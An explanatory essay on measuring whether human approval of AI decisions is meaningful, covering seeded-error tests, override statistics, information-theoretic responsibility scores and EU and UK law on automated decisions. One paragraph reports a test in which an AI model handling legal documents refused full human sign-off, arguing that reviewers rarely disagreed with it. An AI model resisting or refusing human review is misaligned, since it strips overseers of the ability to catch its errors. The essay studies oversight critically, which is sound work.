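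Training does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those who got the original suggestions scored 84.9 percent on average, while those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether physicians without the course would have done worse.

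Advice from an AI system may be no more persuasive than advice from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. An office that replaced its model with a confident senior colleague might therefore have much the same problem.

### Approval in public offices

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories based on age, education, work history and other data. The category determined how much support a person got. The offices' advisers had the right to change the category but were in a poor position to do so.

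According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The way the system presented its results made it hard to tell whether they suited a particular person. In some places, managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared questions from higher authorities. By its rules, the Polish system might have belonged at level 4 or 5 on the ten-level scale. But where managers prohibited overrides, the advisers could not use their formal right to change a category.

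Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with tax records, and differences often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, in part because performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

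The two cases call for different remedies. More time per case would have helped the Polish advisers, except those whose managers had forbidden overrides. In Australia, extra time might only have produced more notices unless the agency also changed its targets. A grader should therefore ask reviewers what happens to them when they disagree with the system, and compare their answers with the number of overrides in each office. If one office never overrides the system and another with similar cases often does, the difference is probably due to the manager rather than the model.

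### Too many objections, and some designs that help

A reviewer who rejects good proposals also does harm. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, by radiology societies from several countries, lists this tendency, known as algorithm aversion, alongside automation bias.

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed a browser game after more than 40,000 plays. Players had to approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Players caught every threat in 35.2 percent of cases, but some did so by denying nearly every command. The share falls to 20.8 percent when counting only cases where players also blocked no more than one in five of the safe commands.

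People can also lower the accuracy of a system that outperforms them. In a trial with 50 physicians, which Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent on difficult diagnoses, and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers proposed that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or may have asked the model poor questions, but they didn't test either explanation. If the first explanation is right, an override can be evidence of a reviewer's independence and still be a mistake.

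Review can still work. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual two readings, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. Sánchez suggests that the kind of task may explain the difference from the GPT-4 trial. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one.

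Several designs try to show users what to check before they approve an agent's work. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, instead of approving each command in advance. YoloFS still interrupts when the agent tries to open something sensitive, such as a password file, because no one can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, and users had fewer decisions to make. That should reduce fatigue, but it does not prove that users would spot a bad change in the final list.

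Mitchell and colleagues recommend having the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the system's. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Early evidence suggests users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less, which could tempt a company to remove the features that work.

People who stop reading approval prompts may also start overseeing the system in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. Their approval step had become nominal, but they still exercised some control by interrupting. A grader who looked only at approvals would miss that control, so the line on the grading sheet about who can stop an action should include anyone who regularly interrupts the system while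 it works.

### Running a seeded-error test

To measure how many wrongful denials its officers stop, the benefits agency would first need to decide how many to plant. If it wants to show that officers catch more than 80 percent, they have to score somewhat above 80 percent in the test, because an office with a lower true rate could reach 80 percent by luck. The last column below gives the lowest score that an office with a true rate of 80 percent would reach by luck less than one time in 20.

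| Planted errors | Largest margin of error on the catch rate | Catches needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 14 points | 45 (90%) |
| 100 | ± 10 points | 87 (87%) |
| 200 | ± 7 points | 170 (85%) |
| 400 | ± 5 points | 334 (83.5%) |

A hundred planted claims is reasonable for an office of this size. The figures in the table are valid only if each catch is independent of the others. That would not be true if one officer handled most of the planted claims, so the agency should spread them over as many officers as possible. Wrongful payments are a different kind of decision, so testing them requires a separate set of a hundred planted claims.

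The planted claims should be rare, because reviewers who meet an error every few minutes learn to expect one. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of their main set wrong, and threats made up about 34 percent of the commands in Wauters's game. If 2,000 of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims end in a proposed denial, 100 planted wrongful denials would make up about 5 percent of the denials that officers see in a single month, or less than 2 percent if spread over three months. Some of the planted claims should arrive late in the day, because Anthropic's testers did much worse after many prompts.

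The planted errors should also resemble the model's real mistakes. The agency can start with denials that claimants overturned on appeal, then change the names and details. But appeals reveal only the errors that someone noticed and had the energy to fight. The agency should therefore also have experienced staff decide a random sample of old claims from the original files, without seeing what the model proposed. Where they disagree with the model, the agency may have found another kind of error to plant.

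Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through a range of AI reviewers. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. People are also likely to find a missing page harder to notice than a wrong number. For the benefits model, the agency could plant a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter. If the officer can open the original file, the test shows whether she does. If she can't, she has no fair chance of catching the error, and the agency should count such cases separately as a fault in what it shows her.

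A planted denial must never reach a real person. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, and the agency could similarly invent claimants and have the software discard each planted claim after the officer's decision. It should also keep these decisions out of its payment statistics and the model's training data. The agency may need to add staff time for the test so that real claimants don't wait longer while officers review invented ones.

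Officers should know that they will be tested, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could turn the results into performance scores. If they did, officers would have good reason to look for planted claims instead of wrong ones. It is better to report results for the office as a whole, give officers feedback on the errors they missed, and agree on all this with staff beforehand.

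The agency should set the pass mark before it sees any results, because a mark chosen afterwards will tend to be one the office has already met. No single mark suits every kind of error. The agency might require reviewers to catch 80 percent of wrongful denials, which can leave a household unable to pay rent, but only 50 percent of small overpayments, which it can recover.

Along with the catch rate, the agency should measure the share of *sound* proposals that officers reject. An officer who rejected half of all proposals at random would catch about half of the planted errors without reading any of them. A reviewer who rejected every accusation from Michigan's error-prone fraud-detection software would usually have been right, but with a good model the same habit would block mostly correct decisions. The agency can measure this by mixing in a few hundred invented claims in which the model's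 proposed denial is correct. To pass, officers should catch enough bad denials while rejecting only a small share of the good ones, perhaps 5 percent. The agency should also confirm that a rejection stops the letter from going out.

If the office fails, a second round can help explain why. The agency could give some officers similar planted claims, allow 20 minutes for each, and hide the model's verdict until the officers have made their own decision. If they now catch nearly all the errors, the cause is probably workload or deference to the model. If they still miss most of them, they may lack the evidence or the skill, and more time alone will not help.

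Suppose the officers stop 12 of the 100 planted denials and reject 6 of 300 sound ones. Allowing for chance, their true catch rate is probably between 7 and 20 percent, about what one would expect from people with time to look properly into one claim in ten. The blank line for denials on the grading sheet can now read "Officers stopped 12 of 100 planted wrongful denials and rejected 2 percent of sound ones", followed by the test dates. The entry for payments stays blank until the agency tests those too, and the agency needs to repeat both tests whenever the model, the screen or the officers' workload changes substantially.

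## Putting a number on nominal approval

The benefits agency now knows that its officers stopped only 12 of 100 planted wrongful denials. It also has figures that don't require a test, such as how often officers override the model and how long they spend on each claim. A manager who wants to keep the agency at level 5 on the ten-level scale could probably find a number to support her, and so could an auditor who thinks it belongs at level 8.

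### The override rate

The override rate is the easiest measure to get, because the software already logs every acceptance and rejection, but it is easy to misread. An approval rate of 97 percent could come from rubber-stamping, or from a perfect reviewer if 3 percent of the proposals were bad.

Each of the three offices below reviews 10,000 proposals and rejects 300 of them.

| Office | Bad proposals received | Bad proposals stopped | Good proposals rejected |
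|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Inattentive | 2,000 | 240 | 60 |
| Random | 100 | 3 | 297 |

If *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of good proposals that reviewers reject, then

override rate = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*

and knowing the left-hand side alone leaves three unknowns on the right.

A grader can narrow the possibilities by estimating *b*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If a model is wrong 20 percent of the time and reviewers override 3 percent of its proposals, they catch at most 15 percent of its errors. But if both rates are 3 percent, the reviewers could be catching every error or rejecting proposals at random.

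AI systems can make the same mistake when they argue about oversight. In a test described in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), an AI model handling legal documents refused to accept full human sign-off on its decisions about privilege, the rule that lets a party withhold some documents from the other side. It argued in part that human review hardly changed the outcomes, because reviewers agreed with it 99.1 percent of the time. It also mentioned a case with 412,000 documents. At that rate, reviewers would disagree with it on about 3,700 of them, and review would be well worth having if even a few hundred of those were privileged documents about to go to the opposing lawyers.

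A low override rate can even be a sign of strong human control. Aghion and Tirole point out that anyone who counts overrulings must correct for self-censorship, since a subordinate may not propose a project he knows his superior will reject. Something similar can happen with software. Suppose the agency's officers kept rejecting denials the model had based on one-off work bonuses, until the developer changed the model to ignore bonuses. Overrides would then fall because the model now matched the officers' judgment.

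A high correction rate is no more conclusive than a low one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the statistics.

### Time, catches and changed outcomes

*Review time* can show that nobody examined a claim. An officer who accepts a 12-page file after four seconds has not read it. Longer times prove much less, partly because many systems record how long a proposal waited, not how long anyone looked at it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The study suggests that a growing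 backlog could explain the delay, though the reviewers might also have been reading more carefully.

Written comments are better evidence of attention. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of code changes that received a human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading. Reviewers who make a real effort may also find little if they run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

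The *catch rate* is the most direct measure of whether reviewers stop errors, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the model's own. Ghanem checks this by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the model's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. A ratio of 1 means the model's errors are no harder to catch than the planted ones. Suppose officers at another office miss 20 percent of planted errors but 60 percent of the model's, for a ratio of 3. If the model gets 5 percent of claims wrong, an estimate based on the planted errors would be that 1 percent of all claims end in an uncaught error, but the true figure would be 3 percent.

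A ratio above 1 has two likely causes. Some claims, such as those from people with irregular self-employment, are hard for both the model and the officer. The officer may also read the model's verdict before forming her own view, which, as Ghanem notes, makes her errors depend on the model's.

The *share of outcomes that would differ without the reviewer* is closest to what most people mean by a reviewer's effect. If every proposal would otherwise take effect, this share initially equals the override rate. But if officers reverse 20 denials in a month and 5 of those claimants would have won on appeal, the officers have changed only 15 final outcomes. The figure also leaves out earlier influence, such as the change to how the model treats bonuses, and it counts bad reversals along with good ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats mistaken human intervention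 as a risk that oversight should reduce. A grader should therefore list helpful and harmful changes separately.

### Control without information

The catch rate can also give a rough number for Aghion and Tirole's model. In that model, the subordinate has effective authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the superior's chance of learning the facts and *e* is the subordinate's.

Suppose the benefits model has a usable answer for 95 percent of claims (*e* = 0.95). If officers properly investigated 80 percent of claims, the model would have effective authority over 19 percent of them (0.2 × 0.95). If they investigated only 10 percent, its share would rise to about 86 percent (0.9 × 0.95), with no change to the procedure manual. The catch rate of 12 percent suggests that *E* is about 0.12 for denials, assuming that officers stop every bad denial they properly investigate. The model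 would then have effective authority over about 84 percent of denials.

The model also explains why *E* might fall. A superior keeps investigating until a little more effort would cost her more than it is worth, and she gains

(1 − *αe*)*B*

from learning the facts, where *B* is the value of her preferred choice and *α* again measures how well the subordinate's choices serve her. With *e* at 0.95, learning the facts is worth 0.43*B* if *α* is 0.6, but only about 0.10*B* if *α* is 0.95. An officer with a better model therefore has less reason to check it. This is close to Endsley's automation conundrum, except that nobody has to lose concentration or skill. The officer checks less because checking has become a poorer use of her time.

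Deadlines have a similar effect. In a version of the model where each day of investigation delays the project, a superior with a short deadline makes only a cursory check. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking.

However, a proposal that goes unchallenged may still have been reviewed. Aghion and Tirole also describe a superior who knows she would prefer something else but lets minor matters pass so that subordinates keep showing initiative. A benefits officer might notice that a payment is $3 too high and approve it anyway, because correcting it would delay somebody's rent. In the log, this looks the same as inattention. Planted errors should therefore be serious enough that an officer who noticed one would act on it.

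### A score from information theory

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a single score for how much a person contributes to a system's decisions. They wanted to test the claim that keeping a human "in the loop" preserves meaningful control. Their main example is a weapon that identifies targets but cannot fire without an operator's involvement.

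The score uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0. If *Y* is the AI's recommendation and *X* is the person's choice, then

human share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the person's choice before anyone sees the recommendation, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is 0 if the recommendation always determines the choice, and 1 if the two are unrelated.

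Suppose the benefits model recommends denying 20 percent of claims, and officers reverse 1 percent of each kind of recommendation in an ordinary month. (They rejected 2 percent of sound denials in the seeded-error test, perhaps because they knew that a test was coming.) The month's 10,000 claims would divide like this:

| | Officer pays | Officer denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends payment | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
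| Model recommends denial | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,940 | 2,060 | 10,000 |

The quickest way to find the remaining uncertainty is to take the joint entropy of the four cells in the middle and subtract the entropy of the recommendations:

*H*(*X*|*Y*) = *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*) = 0.803 − 0.722 = 0.081 bits

The entropy of the officers' choices, *H*(*X*), is 0.734 bits, so the human share is 0.081 / 0.734, or about 0.11. (A later paper by Douer and Meyer misprints the formula and subtracts *H*(*X*), which would give 0.09.)

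The officers changed 100 of the 10,000 claims, a reversal rate of 1 percent. The score of 0.11 does not mean that they decided 11 percent of the claims. It is higher than the reversal rate because entropy gives a lot of weight to rare outcomes.

Douer and Meyer then calculate what the score would be if the person were perfectly rational and knew how good the machine was. The score depends mostly on which of them is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. If the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of this ability, is more than double the person's, the person's share falls below 0.2, and if it is more than triple, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally good, the share is between 0.4 and 0.6, and if they are equally poor, between 0.6 and 0.8. So giving someone the final say does not guarantee them much influence on the result.

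The score can also be the same whether a machine waits for approval or goes ahead unless a person stops it, because it does not account for time or what happens when nobody responds. A grader could not use it to tell whether the agency was at level 5 or level 6.

### Two experiments with rectangles

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on students in Tel Aviv. Each student played a factory inspector who had to accept or reject items. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green square showed an automatic classifier's verdict. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. They made 100 decisions with each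 of two classifiers, and the first 50 with each were practice.

In the first experiment, 60 students used two classifiers, one that was right 69 percent of the time and another that was right 87 percent. Working alone, half the students could reach at most about 69 percent accuracy on the rectangles they were given, and the other half could reach at most about 87 percent on theirs.

| Best accuracy of the person alone | Accuracy of the classifier alone | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
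|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 69% | 87% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 87% | 69% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 87% | 87% | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The largest gap between prediction and result is in the second row, where people with poor information had a good classifier. They should have nearly always followed it, but they overestimated their own ability and often went against it, so their human share was almost four times the predicted level. Together, person and classifier did about as well as a classifier with 84 percent accuracy. These students would have scored better by always copying the coloured square.

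In the second experiment, all 30 students had the difficult rectangles and used two classifiers that were equally good at telling good items from defective ones. One had a threshold that suited the students' scoring rules. The other flagged 99.6 percent of defective items but also 65 percent of good ones. The predicted human shares were 0.12 with the well-matched classifier and 0.73 with the other, and the measured shares were 0.43 and 0.85. This confirmed the unusual prediction that people should take more control from a very capable machine if its designers weighed errors differently than they do. For example, if the benefits model was set to favour denial to save money, an officer who cared more about claimants should override it more often, even if it was better than she was at judging eligibility.

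In both experiments, students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured pattern. A questionnaire might therefore be a simple first check on an office, although Douer and Meyer found that the ratings depended more on how good people thought the classifier was than on what they had contributed. The students also learned after every decision whether they were right, while a benefits officer who approves a wrongful denial may never find out.

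### Random reversals and experts who agree

The score is unsafe as a grade because it rests on the assumption that any variation the machine's output doesn't explain comes from the person's judgement. If the officers in the agency example had picked their 100 reversals at random, the table of claims and the score of 0.11 would be the same. An officer who ignored both the file and the model and denied one claim in five at random would score the maximum of 1.

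The opposite error affects good reviewers. Suppose another office has an excellent model, and its officers decide every claim from the original file before they see the recommendation. They disagree with it on only 1 claim in 1,000, because both are nearly always right. Their score is about 0.02, even though they would have reached almost all the same decisions without the model. Here are the two offices beside the agency, with invented catch rates for the other two:

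| Office | Recommendations reversed | Planted wrongful denials stopped | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency | 1% | 12% | 0.11 |
| Careful officers, excellent model | 0.1% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Reversals chosen at random | 5% | 5% | 0.37 |

The score ranks the random office first and the careful one last. It accurately measures how closely last month's decisions followed the recommendations, but not what the officers would do if the recommendations got worse.

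*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) partly corrects this with a method for judging a single past decision. Its opening example is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned. Such systems often raise false alarms, so whether the resignation was fair depends partly on how much attention the warning deserved.

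Their method compares what a person believed after seeing everything with what she would have believed from the system's information alone, and from her own information alone:

human share = *D*(final, system only) / [*D*(final, system only) + *D*(final, own only)]

*D* measures the distance between two sets of beliefs. If the system's information and a person's own would separately have led her to the same belief, she scores 0.5, so an expert no longer loses all credit for agreeing with a good machine. It is hard to know what she would have believed from each alone. An investigator can estimate this from the file and the model's output, but the calculation assumes that she combined the two correctly.

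A separate score measures how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It equals 1 if she took the best available action and shrinks exponentially as her choice gets worse. An action 2 units worse than the best one scores 0.14. If the investigator measured the same gap in units half the size, it would be 4 units and the score would be 0.02, so the score means little unless everyone has agreed on the units beforehand.

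### Three ways to score weak approval

To grade **by formal role**, the grader would look up what the rules and software require, and put the agency at level 5 because an officer must accept each decision. This grade is easy to check, and two graders will seldom disagree about it. It also reflects a real constraint, since nothing goes out until an officer accepts it, however carelessly she works. An office does not get a worse grade for buying a better model, and it cannot excuse a missing approval step by saying that its staff are attentive. The main weakness of this method is that it would have given Australia's Robodebt scheme credit for reviews that staff did not properly carry out.

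**Grading by measured effect** would mean counting how many outcomes the officers changed, or using a score like Douer and Meyer's. People who depend on a decision have good reason to want this, since a right to reject it does not help a claimant if nobody uses it. It also protects the officers. Douer and Meyer warn that calling people responsible when they contributed very little can expose them to unjustified legal liability and self-blame. But the grade depends on the model as much as on the reviewers. If the model made fewer mistakes, the officers would have less to correct, and the grade would move towards unreviewed action even if they worked as before. Managers could also improve the grade by telling staff to reverse more decisions.

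**By capacity to intervene when it matters.** The grader would ask how many bad proposals the officers would stop if the model started making them. The best argument for this rule is that people want human approval mostly as protection against failures that have not happened yet. Suppose a faulty update made 600 of the agency's 2,000 monthly denials wrong. At the catch rates in the table of offices, the careful officers would stop about 570 of them, the agency's officers 72 and the random office 30. The rule ranks the offices in the order most people would expect.

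The capacity to override an AI takes more than skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions that include knowing that overrides are allowed, training on cases where the AI is wrong, seeing the AI's confidence and limits when deciding, and facing no career penalty for an override. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, adds that the organisation must be willing to bear the consequences of an override. An officer might spot 95 percent of planted errors but keep quiet about real ones because rejections slow down her team.

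This rule also relies on a test whose errors may not resemble the next real one. Officers who catch misread payslips might miss a new kind of error, and bad proposals would be even harder to catch if the system were trying to get them accepted.

### Recording a disputed grade

The three rules give the agency these levels on the ten-level scale, where level 8 is its grade if nobody reviews anything:

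| Rule | Denying a claim | Paying a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Formal role | 5 | 5 |
| Measured effect | 8 (officers changed 20 of 2,000) | 8 (officers changed 80 of 8,000) |
| Capacity to intervene | 8 (officers stopped 12 of 100 planted errors) | Not tested |

The manager's level 5 and the auditor's level 8 are both accurate, but they measure different things. The formal grade shows what happens when the office is empty, and the tested grade shows how much protection the officers provide. The grading sheet should show both, for example "Denials: level 5 by role, level 8 by test". It should also include the number of changed outcomes, but that number shouldn't set the grade, because it can be the same for the careful office and one that never looks at the cases.

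Averaging the grades of 5 and 8 would be a mistake because the result, 6.5, would suggest something like a veto window, which the agency doesn't have. If officers properly read about 1,000 claims a month and the office can identify them, grading those separately from the other 9,000 is better. The sheet should then record who chooses which claims get read, since this may depend on how the model sorts the queue.

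If a form has room for only one number, the grader should use the formal grade if the officers pass the test and the grade for unreviewed action if they fail. An office that has not run a test keeps its formal grade with the word "untested" beside it, so payments would stay at level 5 for now. Until there is a test, the agency can at least audit a sample of the decisions where the officer agreed with the model, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests.

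This gives an office that expects to fail a reason never to run the test. Any policy that offers lighter controls in return for human approval should therefore require a pass first. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula for financial institutions, for example, the agency's model would be in the lowest risk tier if the human approval counted and in the highest if it did not, which is too large a reward for approval that has not been tested.

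The sheet should also record what the dispute is about and what would settle it. Suppose the manager objects that the planted denials were unrealistically subtle. The grader could write: "The test gives level 8. The manager disputes the choice of planted errors. Repeat the test with 100 denials modelled on ones overturned on appeal. Change to level 5 if officers stop at least 87 of them and reject no more than 5 percent of sound denials."

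## How courts and regulators tell a decision from a formality

The manager and the auditor can record their dispute on the grading sheet and leave it open, but a court has to settle such a dispute. The EU, the UK and California have special rules for decisions made without people, and someone who has lost a benefit or a job may need to know whether those rules apply.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces legal limits on automated decisions to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing in decisions that involved judging someone's behaviour. An EU directive generalised the rule in 1995, and since May 2018 it has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly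 significant effects on them.

The word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid. A lender whose software refuses 500 applications a day could hire a clerk to click "confirm" on each one, and on a literal reading none of the refusals would be solely automated. Regulators and judges therefore had to work out how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. In effect, they were grading human involvement on a scale with two levels, sufficient and insufficient.

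Article 22 still allows a solely automated decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

### Token involvement

The EU's data protection authorities published guidelines on Article 22 in 2017 and revised them in 2018. Under the guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, as when an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result. However, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before making it final, according to a passage that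 Zwenneblog (2022) quotes in Dutch.

A reviewer needs authority, competence and data to be able to change a decision, and influence refers to whether she actually does so. Polish employment advisers whose managers prohibited overrides lacked authority. Many of the Australian staff who processed Robodebt notices were supposed to review them but hardly influenced the outcome.

The guidelines don't specify how much influence is enough. Officers at the benefits agency reverse 20 of the 2,000 denials the model proposes each month, so they influence those 20. Whether they influence the other 1,980 depends on whether anyone reads the files.

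### A score that is already a decision

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

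The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases, so the CJEU concluded that the score played a "determining role".

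The judges worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The bank might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

If a bank clerk nearly always follows a score she can't check, the score would probably meet both conditions for raising an advisory grade, which would put it at level 5 on the ten-level scale. The CJEU's classification is stricter because Article 22 protects the person being scored, who needs an explanation from someone. An integration grade describes who can stop the outcome, and the bank can still lend to someone with a low score.

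The ruling is also hard to apply to a good reviewer. At the careful office, where officers decide each claim before they see the model's recommendation, they would also deny almost every claim with a low rating, but they would not be drawing on the rating. A court would need to find out why the officers' decisions match the ratings. The CJEU could skip this step because the German court had already found that the score normally determined what the lender did.

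The EDPS recommends something similar for advisory systems, though it stresses that it is not interpreting the law. It says organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is acting alone and design their oversight accordingly. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

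### Uber's fraud team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human review in detail in the case of four Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that people had made the decisions to close the accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes a process in which software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then decided what to do. Uber instructed them in its protocols to consider facts beyond the software's output. As described, this process looks much like what the EU guidelines require.

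In April 2023 the court nevertheless found that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that it had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating his account, so the court found real human involvement plausible enough in his case.

WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases the team had settled after talking to a driver. Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, reports that the judges overturned the lower court on this point, finding the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act".

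A written procedure was not enough, and Uber lost because it couldn't show what its reviewers contributed. But the evidence that saved it in the fourth case was weak. An interview gives a reviewer information the software lacks, but it doesn't show that the information could have changed her decision. A grader would want to know how many drivers kept their accounts after such interviews.

The court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same day. *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, lists assigning rides, setting prices and calculating "fraud probability scores" among the decisions that met the legal test in the two cases. The Amsterdam judges therefore treated a score as a decision eight months before the CJEU did.

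In Uber's latest case, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from its French counterpart, CNIL. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings, with what the Dutch authority called a complete absence of human intervention. Uber will appeal and says its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Temporary suspension, during which a driver earns nothing from Uber, is a separate decision from permanent removal for fraud, so human review of removals would not make suspensions any less automated.

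### Influence and oversight in the EU AI Act

How strictly the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates a system depends partly on how much the system influences decisions. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit assessment and eligibility for public benefits. AI systems for these uses are normally classed as "high-risk", which places duties on the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them.

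Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decision-making. The system must also do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
- detect departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
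- prepare for an assessment

At the benefits agency, software that made scanned letters searchable might qualify for the first, and a tool that compared finished rulings and flagged unusual ones might qualify for the third.

However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's finances, health or behaviour. The benefits model almost certainly does this when it compares an applicant's claim with payroll records, so it would be high-risk even if it only advised.

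Before selling the system, the supplier decides whether the exception applies, based on the system's intended use. The supplier therefore has to predict how much the system will influence decisions. It may sincerely describe a fraud score as preparation for a caseworker's assessment, without knowing that caseworkers in a busy office will deny every claim with a score above 70.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse what it produces, and stop it. Article 26 requires an organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also generally requires two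 qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Neither article requires an organisation to plant errors or to catch a particular share of them. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for such tests, since faulty suggestions misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had AI training.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment published on 24 July 2026 moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

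### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, but restricts those that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

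This could affect whether the benefits agency can lawfully deny a claim. A claim supported by a doctor's letter contains health data. If the officer's approval of the denial is not meaningful, the agency needs either the claimant's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a legal basis for the decision or a contract that makes the decision necessary.

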